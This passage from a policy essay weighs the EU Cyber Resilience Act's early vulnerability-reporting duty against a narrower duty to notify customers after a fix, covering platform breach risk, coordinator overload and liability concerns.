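Early reporting can create the danger it is meant to reduce, because a vendor may have to report an exploited flaw before a patch exists. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* points out that the EU's reporting platform will therefore hold a constantly updated list of dangerous, unfixed flaws that attackers would want to see. At least one attacker already knows each flaw that vendors must currently report. Extending the duty to unexploited flaws would add some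 that no attacker has found, so a break-in to the platform would do more damage.

The Act offers some protection against this. A national team can delay sharing a report with other countries' teams if, for example, a coordinated disclosure is under way or a fix is close. The European Commission adopted more detailed terms for such delays in December 2025, according to its summary of the reporting rules, *Cyber Resilience Act*. In rarer cases, ENISA receives only an outline at first. These rules limit how many people see a report, but the team that first receives it still has to store it.

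Coordinators may also be unable to handle the extra work. The National Vulnerability Database stopped routinely analysing every record after submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier, and about 29,000 older records now have no scheduled analysis. Wu and colleagues reported one kind of attack to 67 vendors. If each vendor had been required to send the authorities an early warning, a fuller notice and a final report, that one finding could have produced about 200 documents.

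A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. After repairing a flaw that could have exposed customers' data, the vendor would have 14 days to tell the affected customers which dates and kinds of data were involved and which logs its staff had searched for signs of an attack. Attackers would learn little from the notice because the flaw would already be closed. The vendor could send a copy to a public body for its statistics, but no public body would have to store anything. The bakery in the hypothetical case would hear about the flaw by mid-July.

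The customer would still be told nothing during the five months when it was exposed, and a vendor that never finished the repair would never have to send a notice. Requiring notice by a set date, perhaps six months after the report, whether or not the flaw is fixed, could close the second gap, though the researcher may have published the flaw by then.

The vendor would also decide whether a flaw was serious enough to require a notice, so it could avoid some notices by rating flaws lower. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a remedy for jailbreaks that could also work here. Developers would publish their grading rules, and an independent expert would hear appeals. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the developer would include such decisions in its published statistics.

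Fear of lawsuits would be harder to remove. A company that expects customers to use its notices against it has a reason to investigate less thoroughly and write less down. The Cyber Resilience Act's rule that a notification doesn't in itself increase liability is a sensible model, but it protects only the act of reporting. A customer could still sue over the flaw after learning of it from the notice.
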